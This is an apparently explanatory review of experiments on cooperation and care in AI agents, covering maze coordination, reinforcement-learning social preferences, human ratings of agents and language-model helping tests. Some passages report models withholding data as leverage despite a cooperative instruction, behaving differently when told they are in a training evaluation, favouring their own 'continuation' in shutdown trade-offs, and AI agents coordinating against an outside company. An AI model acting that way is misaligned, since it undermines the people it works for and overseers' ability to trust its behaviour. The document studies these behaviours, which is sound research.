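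In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) let pairs of agents talk freely while solving six-by-six mazes. Each agent saw about half the squares, and the two had to agree on every move. The researchers scored each run by the share of the shortest route that the agents had covered. If the route had eight steps and the agents stopped two steps from the goal, they scored 0.75.

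The study tested 32 models, each alone and paired with a copy of itself. To separate teamwork from the difficulty of combining two half-maps, it also gave both halves to a single agent. Most models could solve at least part of the maze alone, but nearly all did worse with a copy. In one failure, a copy of Grok-3 gave positions as row then column, and its partner read them as column then row. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) were the same in either order, so the mismatch went undetected at first.

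The order of speaking mattered too. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. o3 set out a clear system of coordinates when it spoke first, but tended to copy its partner's looser style when it spoke second. Even a single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it.

Mixed pairs sometimes scored outside the range of the two models' scores with their own copies. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored lower together than either did with a copy of itself. Grok-3-mini scored close to its usual level with several partners, partly because it challenged mistaken moves. A more deferential partner might have seemed kinder but would have left those mistakes uncorrected.

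### Why the results differ

In all three studies, models that could handle a task alone often failed when success depended on a shared interpretation. The studies differ on how much an unfamiliar partner hurts performance, and differences between the games probably explain much of this. In Cat and Dog, the outcome can depend on one signal that nobody can correct. In Hanabi, misreading a hint usually loses the team a card or a life, and later hints still carry their literal meaning. Agents in the maze can ask what a coordinate means, although many do not.

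The studies also differ on whether stronger models coordinate better. They generally did in Hanabi and the mazes, where a player has to keep track of a lot of information. The results were mixed in Cat and Dog, which requires very little of that. General ability may help more reliably with supporting tasks, such as tracking information, than with judging what a stranger will understand. This explanation is tentative because the three studies used different models and instructions, and the models in the Hanabi and maze studies are now well behind the strongest available.

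### Failing together despite a shared goal

The Cat and Dog prompt gave both players the goal of maximising their joint reward, and both lost 10 points for a wrong guess. A model that invented a private code gained nothing from doing so. Its failure is not evidence that it was unwilling to help, just as the two Waymo cars were not blocking each other out of hostility.

The models' explanations suggest that they mistook an arbitrary code for an obvious one, which is a simpler cause than never having adopted the goal in the prompt. They may not have really adopted that goal, but a model that cared only about its own points would also have wanted the wall removed. Where the researchers could read a model's private reasoning, it closely matched the explanation the model gave. They could not check this for closed models such as GPT-5.2, and they accept that their experiments do not separate poor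 reasoning about the partner from a failure to see that no convention existed.

An agent that follows the written rule has not necessarily become more considerate. The rule stops Alice from making Bob guess, but the goal in the prompt was the same with and without it, and neither version mentions the partner's interests. Correcting Alice's estimate of what Bob would understand was enough to raise Grok 4.1 Fast's score from −0.75 to 5 points, and a selfish Alice who wanted those points would follow the rule just as closely.

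Training can have the same effect. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rated Hanabi moves. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points, and its success rate rose from about 61 to 72 percent in a different cooperative game, in which a group guesses numbers that must add up to a hidden total. The model also improved from 37.2 to 43.6 percent at answering questions about events in very long texts, a task with no partner. Better tracking of information would explain all three gains, so the gains in the two games don't show that the model became more willing to help. To find that out, researchers would need to test it where helping brings it no private gain.

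## Trained agents whose interests diverge from their partners'

A researcher who trains an agent can choose how much a partner's payoff counts in the agent's reward. For example, an agent trained on its own points plus half its partner's has a care weight of 0.5, if training succeeds. Researchers can then see how the weight affects the agent's behavior in games where the players' interests partly conflict.

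### Orientation as an angle

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took a different formula from psychology. They turned social value orientation, the weight people give to their own and others' outcomes, into an angle:

angle = arctan(others' average reward ÷ own reward)

The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° if they get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward when the actual division differs from it:

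training reward = own reward − k × |target angle − actual angle|

Here k sets the size of the penalty. McKee and colleagues write it as w, but it is not a care weight, and the target angle is only roughly one. The table uses an invented k of 0.1 per degree to show how three agents would value the same four outcomes.

| Own reward | Others' average | Target 45° | Target 90° | Care weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
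| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 15 |
| 0 | 1 | −4.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | −4.5 | 0 | 10 |

The agent with a 45° target wants equality. If it has 5, it would rather the others had 5 than 10, and it would even prefer 4 for everyone to 5 for itself and 10 for the rest. The agent with a 90° target likes the others to have more than it does. But if it has nothing, it is indifferent between their getting 1 and their getting 10, because the angle is 90° either way. Researchers therefore know exactly which preferences they have built into these agents, but a larger angle does not simply mean a larger w.

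### Apples and a polluted river

McKee and colleagues trained agents with different targets in two five-player games. In HarvestPatch, players collect apples worth 1 point each. An apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so whoever eats the last apple in a patch destroys the patch. Sparing that apple means giving up a guaranteed point now for a future supply that any other player can ruin. In Cleanup, apples grow only while a nearby river stays clean. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, while the others can stay and keep eating.

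The researchers drew the five players for each game from a population of 30. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the group's total reward and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
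|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Selfish agents stripped the patches and left the river dirty. Agents with a 45° target did hardly better in Cleanup, possibly because the formula gives the same result for an equal division whether everyone has almost nothing or plenty.

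The uniform 90° populations earned much more, but very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to eat, but someone still had to eat the apples, so most agents worked for the group while a few specialised in collecting them. Varied populations avoided this inequality, and in Cleanup they also earned far more in total. A strong built-in concern for others therefore did not guarantee a good result for the group, just as devotion did not help the two friends who each went to the other's favourite entertainment.

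McKee and colleagues observed one successful varied population in each game for 100 episodes to see how the targets affected individual agents. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left a patch's last apple unpicked and kept further away from other players, which protected the patches. In Cleanup, they removed more pollution and more often set off for the river while they could still see apples. The researchers had drawn the targets at random, so the targets probably caused these differences, although one population per game is a small sample. The agents still behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets specified.

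Training with partners of varied orientations may also build skill. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that agents with varied orientations developed usefully different policies in several kinds of dilemma. Agents that learned a best response to this variety coped better with unfamiliar partners in some situations. An agent can gain this skill from generous partners without becoming generous itself, because its best response may be to take advantage of them.

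### The Coins game

Coins is a simpler game, with two players in a small room. Each player has a colour, and coins of both colours appear on the floor. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

A player with care weight w values taking the partner's coin at 1 − 2w. If the coin would otherwise go unused, the player takes it when w is below one half. If the partner would otherwise collect it, leaving it is worth w, because the partner gains a point, so the player takes it only when w is below one third.

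McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents with targets of 0° and 45° in this game. The 0° agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave any. The pair's total reward stayed around zero, as expected if players ignore colour, because a matching coin adds 1 to the total and a mismatched coin subtracts 1. The 45° agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid their partner's coins, and the total rose markedly.

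In Coins, an agent's speed at collecting coins can be measured separately from its willingness to leave some for its partner, whereas a shared kitchen score combines skill and care. Because researchers know each agent's orientation in advance, they could also use these agents to check whether a proposed test of care works.

### Helping by widening a partner's choices

All these designs assume that a partner's points measure what is good for the partner. But a designer often doesn't know what a human partner wants. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques made an early attempt to address this problem in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). They trained a helper to increase the choices open to another agent, the leader, reasoning that more options are useful for most goals.

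They measured choice in three ways:

- Discrete choice is the number of different states the leader can reach within a set number of steps.
- Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is, and is highest when many states are about equally likely.
- Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and measures how evenly the leader's policy spreads its probability over the available actions.

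In each experiment, Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the leader and fixed its policy. They then trained the helper, rewarding it for how much choice the leader had.

The first environment was a small grid. In one layout, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. The helper learned to do this when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps. In another layout, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end, so the helper only had to keep out of the way. When the helper measured the leader's options over only a few steps but valued the future highly, it blocked the entrance. The leader would have had few places to go in the dead end, so blocking it preserved its options but kept it from reaching the apple.

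The second environment was a version of level-based foraging in which two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper earned nothing for apples, but the leader did about as well as with a helper trained on the leader's own reward. In the third, a game of tag, three helpers learned to protect the leader from pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers shared its reward directly. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because how much choice the leader has changes at every step, which gives the helpers much more frequent feedback than the occasional catch.

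In the last two environments, the helper's reward was the leader's immediate choice. The researchers calculated this from the leader's policy, whereas a helper working with a person would have to estimate it by watching them. Immediate choice is also an odd measure of what is good for someone. A leader that is equally likely to move in any of four directions scores 2 bits, while one that has a clear destination and moves toward it 97 percent of the time scores only about 0.24. A helper that maximized this measure would sometimes do better by keeping its partner undecided.

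### Another task, or a kind of care?

The helper at the door has no reward of its own to give up. Its task is to stand on the switch, just as a kitchen agent's task is to make soup. A sceptic could therefore say that the designers have only set a new task and called it altruism.

An objective that came from training can still be care, just as people's concern for their children is still concern even though evolution and upbringing shaped it. Saying that the agent only wants its reward is also a weak objection, because the same reasoning would make a nurse selfish for finding satisfaction in her patients' recovery. An agent whose objective includes its partner's payoff as an end in itself comes closer to care than one that helps in order to be helped.

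A more important question is whether the agent pursues the partner's good or some quantity that usually goes along with it. In the dead end, pursuing that quantity was no longer good for the leader, but the helper pursued it anyway. A person who cared about the leader would have noticed that it wanted the apple and stepped aside. Agents trained on a partner's points would face the same problem if the partner wanted something that earned no points, such as a rest.

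McKee and colleagues observed their apple-gathering agents in the games those agents had trained in, so it is also unclear how far the behaviour extends. An agent that spares apples there may have acquired a general preference about how rewards are divided between players, or only a habit of stopping at the last apple. Training with a known orientation therefore gives good reason to attribute a limited kind of care, for a specified quantity in familiar settings. Attributing anything broader would need evidence from situations in which following the habit would not serve the partner's good.

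### Ability profiles from the Melting Pot contest

A tester who didn't train an agent usually has to infer its interests from its behaviour. Melting Pot is a test suite with more than 50 multi-agent environments and over 250 scenarios. It puts the tested agents among background players supplied by the testers, in situations that may involve trust, deception, competition or returning favours. Twenty-three teams entered a contest based on it, and the organisers tested the teams' agents in 51 scenarios they had not seen.

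In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the results to estimate what each entry was good at. The organisers had labelled every scenario with the demands it made, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following conventions. Their model gives each entry an ability for each of seven demands, and a single "base chance". It predicts a score between 0 and 1 by multiplying seven numbers, one for each demand. Each number is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and the base chance if it doesn't.

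Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. If the scenario requires only reciprocity, the prediction falls to 0.6 × 0.9⁶, or about 0.32. The researchers fitted the abilities and base chance to each entry's actual scores, then checked the predictions against held-out results.

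High scorers had a higher base chance, but their abilities were not uniformly high. Some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity, following conventions, and a demand called "prosocial newcomers". The contest's organisers had reported that the winner used hand-written rules tailored to particular environments. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that leading entries gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought little benefit.

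That suspicion is reasonable, but the base chances are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Most demands occur in few scenarios, so most of the numbers the model multiplies come from the base chance. An entry that scores well overall is therefore likely to get a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success.

The labels are also a problem. The organisers began with 16 demands, and Tešić and colleagues kept only seven, dropping duplicates and any demand that was not associated with lower scores. "Teaching" and "sanctioning" applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the ability they report as teaching could equally be sanctioning. The model predicted several entries poorly, and the published profiles cover only entries for which it explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. It also does not account for the environment, although some agents may simply be better at certain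 maps.

A more basic limit is that the contest score doesn't measure motive. It is the average reward of the tested agents and excludes benefits to the background players. A high reciprocity ability means an entry earns well where reciprocity is called for, which a selfish player would also want to do. The profiles can distinguish one social skill from another and show that a single score hides such differences, but they don't estimate how much an agent would sacrifice for a stranger.

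### Warmth and competence in the eyes of players

Another way to assess an artificial partner is to ask the people who play with it. Psychologists have found that people judge newcomers mainly on warmth (whether their intentions seem good) and competence (whether they can act on those intentions). McKee and colleagues had 501 people judge four Coins agents on both. Two of the agents, one at 0° and one at 45°, played steadily. The program overrode the chosen moves of the other two, also one at 0° and one at 45°, half the time.

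In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents per point. They rated their partner after every game and, after every second game, said which of the last two they preferred. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer than the 0° agents, and the steady agents as more competent than the erratic ones. Several felt guilty about taking coins from a partner that was so nice to them. One person disliked a 0° agent so much that they imagined downloading the program and deleting the character.

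A player's own score with each partner accounted for 36 percent of the variation in preferences. Ratings of warmth and competence accounted for 44 percent, and they still helped predict preferences after the researchers controlled for the score. In the third study, 301 people played with one agent each and then chose whether to play again with the same agent or alone. Ratings again predicted the choice better than the score did, which matters because people were now acting on their preference, not just reporting it.

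In the second and third studies, the researchers added 2 points to both players' rewards for every coin taken, so that neither player could lose points. Taking the partner's coin then gave the taker 3 points and the partner none. The researchers say that this preserved the dilemma, but it did so only when the partner would otherwise have got the coin. Taking a coin that the partner could never have reached no longer harmed anyone. The main results were similar under both sets of rules.

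### What an impression can reveal

In Coins, people's impressions of an agent's warmth matched the orientation the researchers had built into it. This is evidence that observers can infer an agent's orientation from its behaviour, at least when the game lets the orientation show. But they could see only the behaviour, not the reward behind it. Agents with care weights of 0 and 0.3 would both take every coin of the partner's colour within reach, so nobody could tell them apart by playing with them.

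How much people like a partner can also depend on something other than its orientation. In the first two studies, people preferred the erratic 0° agent to the steady one, although both had the same selfish target. Among partners that seemed equally warm, they also tended to prefer the less competent. McKee and colleagues had not expected this. A likely explanation is that an inefficient selfish agent steals fewer coins, so players had a reason to prefer a clumsy opponent even if it was no kinder.

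Experiments with Hanabi show that people's opinions of a partner may not match the team's score, even when the partners' interests don't differ. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The players did not know which was which. Team scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.71), but the players clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* adds that players found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and felt negatively about it even when the team did well.

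The questionnaire covered whether players trusted the agent, understood its intentions and felt comfortable with it, but not whether they found it warm. The result is weak evidence about kindness in any case, because all the players shared one score. SmartBot uses conventions familiar to human players, which would make it easier to follow and so easier to trust. This kind of trust is closer to expecting a colleague to act predictably than to believing that the colleague wishes you well.

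Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with 241 people and eight agents. The team's final score again only weakly predicted which agents people liked. Three other measures predicted preferences better: how varied an agent's actions were, how well it worked with other programs, and how often it made moves that were plainly good or bad given the information available. A plainly bad move might be discarding a card the agent knew it could play. People seem to hold such moves against a partner even if the team gets a respectable score.

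People's opinions of an agent sometimes match its score. In the Overcooked experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people found the highest-scoring agent less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others. After every game, they also rated it on statements about consistency, human-likeness and enjoyment. None of the statements was about whether the agent seemed to want them to do well.

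*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaire scales for how cooperative a partner seems, using data from 409 people in three studies. In one study, 94 people played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Better scales would make impressions easier to compare across experiments, but they would still measure only how the partner seems to the person rating it.

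This matters most if developers start training agents on the ratings. McKee and colleagues suggest that people's preferences could be a useful training objective, but warn that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. In their Coins study, nobody had trained the agents to be liked, so seeming warm went together with leaving the partner's coins alone. An agent trained for high warmth ratings would earn reward for anything that raised them, even if it didn't help its partner.

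## Language-model agents when helping brings no gain

The researchers who trained the Coins agents knew how much those agents valued a partner's payoff because they wrote it into the reward. Researchers can't look up a language model's care weight, so they have to infer it from the model's choices. But in a game with a shared reward, helping a partner also benefits the helper. Several recent experiments therefore remove the helper's gain. In some, helping has no effect on the helper, and in others it leaves the helper worse off. One experiment includes a situation in which giving leaves the giver worse off and benefits nobody.

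When an agent loses nothing by helping, it should always help if its care weight (w) is positive and be indifferent if w is zero. Consistent refusal is therefore stronger evidence against care than consistent help is for it, because an indifferent agent might help out of habit or because someone told it to.

### Free information in a team of ten

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, simulated a company staffed by ten copies of a language model for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets, and each agent starts with a different set. Each agent always has two tasks. A task requires four pieces of information and earns the agent that submits it $10,000 in fictional revenue.

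On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as many times as it likes. A public directory shows which agents hold each piece. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, so it loses nothing by sharing, but it earns nothing either, because the revenue goes to the agent that submits the task.

Yadav and colleagues prompted every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The best plan is to request missing pieces from every agent that holds them, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. A simple program that followed this plan completed 204 tasks on average, which they use as the ceiling. The language models' averages ranged from 12 to 161.

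A low total could mean that agents did not share, did not ask for what they needed, or forgot to submit. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the system truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling.

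| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly with nothing automated, with team scores of 16.9 and 30.5 percent, but apparently for opposite reasons. o3 came close to the ceiling when the system answered its requests, so it could ask and submit well, but it did badly when the team depended on its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it mainly had to answer, and badly when it had to work out what to ask for. This difference can't be inferred from the team scores alone.

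All eight models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared, so the method is of more lasting interest than the figures. Yadav and colleagues also found almost no correlation (r = 0.16) between the tasks completed and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. With only eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the result does not rule out that more capable models cooperate better.

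### Withholding or overload

The researchers' plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative* distinguishes models that were unwilling to help from models that could not act competently. It treats a low score with automated requests as a sign of unwillingness. This reading is doubtful for o3-mini, which answered 94.6 percent of requests when nothing was automated. An unwilling agent would be unlikely to do that. Yet o3-mini's output fell by about two thirds when the system made the requests for it, which should have made its work easier.

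The agents may have had too many messages to handle. Every round, the system asked every listed holder for every missing piece. At the start, an agent would have received about seven requests a round, and more as copies spread to more holders. Under these conditions, o3-mini answered 76.5 percent of requests. It also submitted only 60.7 percent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95.4 percent. Submitting a finished task takes no generosity, since the agent keeps the revenue, so this drop probably means that o3-mini lost track of its work.

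The two lapses compound. If each of the four pieces arrives 76.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four arrive for about 34 percent of tasks. If 60.7 percent of those tasks are then submitted, that is about 21 percent of all tasks. The earlier rates of 94.6 and 95.4 percent would give 76 percent. This calculation ignores late answers and pieces with several holders, but it shows that a modest decline in answering can cause a large fall in output.

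The agents' written plans are also evidence against deliberate withholding by o3-mini. Each agent had to explain its strategy in a field for private thoughts, and Yadav and colleagues searched these explanations for words such as "withhold" and "leverage". Such words were rare in o3-mini's plans (0.1 percent), even though the runs they searched averaged only 27 tasks, so o3-mini could evidently do badly without planning to withhold anything.

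Overload is not proven either. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 handled the same system of automated requests well. Doubling the team to 20 agents also made little difference to o3-mini, which reached about 47 percent of the new ceiling. A tester could check for overload by limiting the number of requests each agent receives, or by adding irrelevant messages to see if they do the same damage.

The evidence of withholding is stronger for o3. The search found such words in 39.3 percent of its plans, including one that called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". Counting words is a crude measure, because it would also include a plan to leverage data for the team's benefit. But a bonus of $1,000 for each piece shared nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 tasks, while o3-mini's rose by only 20 percent.

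Even this result has more than one explanation. With the bonus, o3 answered 68.6 percent of requests, up from 60.1, but the share of ready tasks it submitted rose much more, from 44.6 to 77.4 percent. When the prompt instead spelled out the best plan in three steps, o3's output rose by 83 percent, although it answered slightly fewer requests than before, so part of its problem was probably disorganisation. GPT-5-mini is harder to classify. Yadav and colleagues first list it among the models that fail to cooperate, then among those limited by competence, because the three steps doubled its output.

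Bargaining doesn't require spite either. An agent that holds back a piece until it gets one in return may expect to earn more over 20 rounds, even though it would lose nothing by sending the piece now. Agents may have bargained more because the prompt showed every agent's revenue in dollars. When the researchers hid the revenues, along with public system messages and the agents' past thoughts, output rose by 22 percent for o3 and 49 percent for GPT-5-mini, but fell by 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

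The instruction to maximise the system's revenue limits what these results can show about care. It amounts to an order to count a teammate's dollar as equal to one's own, which means acting with a w of 1. An agent that shares may only be obeying. An agent that withholds has failed to follow the instruction, but this doesn't show what it would do without one. The experiment therefore tests how well models follow a cooperative instruction at least as much as it tests care.

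### Favours when turns run short

In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) neither told their agents to help nor gave them a shared reward. Two agents work on separate programming tasks in the same collection of files. One agent, the requester, needs a change to a file that the other owns. It should ask a reviewer to make the change, but the reviewer becomes unavailable. The owner can then bypass the review and make the change itself, which the paper calls a favour. The agents never swap roles, so the owner cannot expect a favour in return.

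In one test, the researchers varied how many turns the owner had for each task. Both agents were copies of GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, and each condition had 20 runs.

| Owner's turns per task | Told to help if possible | Tasks with a favour |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 86% |
| 8 | No | 43% |
| 4 | No | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 87% |

With four turns and no instruction to help, the owner still succeeded on 98 percent of its own tasks. The last row shows that four turns were enough to do a favour as well, so inability does not explain why the favours disappeared.

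A small positive care weight w would produce this pattern. Suppose a favour is worth 10 points to the requester. If the owner has turns to spare, it loses nothing by helping, so it will help if w is above zero. If turns are short and the owner expects to lose 3 points by helping, it will help only if w is above 0.3.

But an agent with no concern for the requester could behave the same way if it finished its assigned work first and then dealt with anything else it noticed. When the owner had four turns and an instruction to help, the requester asked it directly in only 7 percent of tasks. In most cases, the owner had to notice a message addressed to the reviewer, and without the instruction it may not have paid attention to it. Under the same limit, one added instruction moved the same model from never helping to nearly always helping, so its usual rate of help is weak evidence about any settled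 motive.

### Separating concern from calculation

Perrault and Wilder tried to separate the possible motives by varying what a model could gain from helping and whom it would help. Motives are also hard to identify outside games. For example, we cannot tell from behaviour alone why AI agents coordinated against an outside company in July 2026.

The experiment used three recent models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The prompt describes a platform on which each model earns credits by doing tasks and pays 10 credits for upkeep each round. A model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. The model being tested chooses between two packages, and each package sets the work or pay for that model and one other.

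In the basic choice, one package pays 40 credits to the other model only, and the alternative pays 40β credits to the chooser only. Perrault and Wilder adjust β until the chooser picks each package half the time. If only these direct payoffs matter, that happens when 40β equals 40w, so β is an estimate of the care weight w. A chooser with a β of 1 then values the other model's credits as much as its own.

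In other packages, the choice determines whether a model shuts down. A chooser with 9 credits can earn 1 more and just survive the round, or earn nothing and shut down so that the other model receives 10,000 credits. In the reverse case, the other model has 9 credits and will shut down if the chooser takes 100 credits for itself.

Perrault and Wilder then used the four comparisons that they had proposed for separating instrumental helping from concern.

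**Private and public choices.** In the private version, the prompt says the other model will not learn of the choice. In the public version, future partners will be able to see it. GPT-5.6 Sol gave other models more when its choices were public, and GLM 5.3 did the same with models unlike itself, so they were probably generous partly to build a reputation. But GLM 5.3 was about as willing to keep a partner running in private as in public, which suggests it had some concern for the partner that did not depend on being seen. Claude Fable 5.1 behaved much the same in both versions.

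A partner can use credits to return a favour, so Perrault and Wilder also used tasks that the models seemed to like, which are harder to use that way. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up some credits to do data labelling rather than tutoring, while Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a mixture. The chooser then picked between two packages that paid the same, one of which gave it less of its preferred work so that its partner got more. Claude Fable 5.1 nearly always chose the package that gave its partner more. GPT-5.6 Sol did so about half the time for a partner described as its own continuation, and less often for others. However, the prompt did not say which tasks the partner liked, so a chooser that kept the labelling for itself may only have doubted that a different model shared its preference.

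Two versions of the prompt describe the partner as an instance with the same trained parameters and history as the chooser, but one calls it the chooser's "own continuation" and the other calls it "a fork". GPT-5.6 Sol was often willing to shut itself down for the continuation, but almost never for the fork. Both would have been equally useful to it, so Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that its concern for another model varies with how close that model seems. The difference may also show concern for itself, since the word "continuation" may have led it to treat the partner as its own future self.

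Some prompts made the partner seem more useful by saying it had similar goals, or less useful by saying it usually spent spare credits on video games. GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for a partner with similar goals as highly as its own, but valued credits for an unspecified different model less. That difference could reflect either calculation or concern. Claude Fable 5.1 valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own. The main exception was the partner that played video games, which it was more willing to let shut down. It may have found that partner less useful or less deserving.

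Perrault and Wilder conclude that calculation explains little of Claude Fable 5.1's generosity in the private and public versions. They attribute mixed motives to GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3. The evidence for Claude Fable 5.1 is better than any single sacrifice could provide because each comparison rules out a different explanation, but all of it comes from one fictional platform.

### When the model expects many repetitions

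In another version, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulated evaluation used for training. The evaluation would run many times under different conditions, and the model's reward would be the average number of credits it accumulated per run.

Even a selfish model can have a reason to be generous to its copies. Suppose it can give up 10 credits so that a copy gets 40. If every copy does the same, and each gives and receives equally often over many runs, each gains an average of 15 credits per exchange it takes part in. To find this solution, a model has to recognise that its copies will probably reason as it does.

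Claude Fable 5.1 began to value credits for its own continuation or a fork more highly than credits for other models, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 simply became less generous. GPT-5.6 Sol still gave some weight to credits for its continuation or a model with similar goals, and gave up preferred tasks for its continuation.

But besides changing the number of repetitions, the new prompt told the model that someone was testing it and that its own credits were the measure of success. The two less generous models may have been following a selfish instruction, just as the agents in the imaginary company may have been following a cooperative one.

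### Giving that helps nobody

Sacrificing something to help others seems better evidence of care than helping without a sacrifice, and language models have made such sacrifices in games without a stated goal. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 percent and its members shared it equally.

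If all seven agents join one pool, each token given returns 0.23 to every agent. The giver loses 0.77 and the other six gain 1.37 in total, so giving requires a w above about 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, gave 5.4. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason at length tend to free-ride. These models are now old, and the pattern was not uniform among them. o3-mini gave more when it reasoned more, averaging 9.3, 11.1 and 12.6 tokens at low, medium and high effort.

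Agents could also join a pool whose members punished and rewarded one another, which gives a selfish agent a reason to contribute. Some models also follow much the same strategy whatever happens. To find out whether a model gives for the sake of others, a tester should therefore check whether it stops when giving no longer helps them.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) included such a check. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player.

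When p is zero, there is no catastrophe to prevent, and the pool returns nothing. A player who contributes 2 units loses 2 and the others gain nothing, so the player's utility changes by −2 + w × 0. That is −2 for every value of w, so no amount of care can justify the contribution. The table shows the average total each model contributed at zero risk when playing with copies of itself.

| Model | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Told that only its own payoff matters |
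|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Four of the five models contributed anyway, and three of them gave roughly an equal share. These four gave about as much when Huynh and colleagues made the prompt's wording neutral. The original prompt could be read as requiring contributions, because it said that the group "must" reach the target and called the pool a climate account. Telling each model that only its own payoff mattered had a much larger effect on three of the four. The researchers call the original pattern a default, meaning that it hardly changes with the stakes. They tried only one selfish goal and no group goal, so the models may have responded to the selfishness or just to having a clear goal.

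Contributions are just as useless once the outcome is certain. The researchers placed each model with five scripted players. In one case, the players always gave 4 units, so the group would reach the target without the model's help. In the other, they always gave nothing, so the target was out of reach. After the result was certain, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna gave almost nothing more. Qwen3-235B still gave about 8 units in the first case and 12 in the second, and Grok 4.20 gave 16 and 11. The prompt did not show the pool's running total, so some of these contributions may have come from arithmetic mistakes.

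Qwen3-235B also stopped giving when its contribution mattered. In groups that mixed two models, the pool was sometimes one round of equal shares short of the target before the last round, and in these cases Qwen3-235B gave nothing 92 percent of the time. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but with one Qwen3-235B among them they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B's contributions seem to have depended more on the round number than on anyone's interests, including its own.

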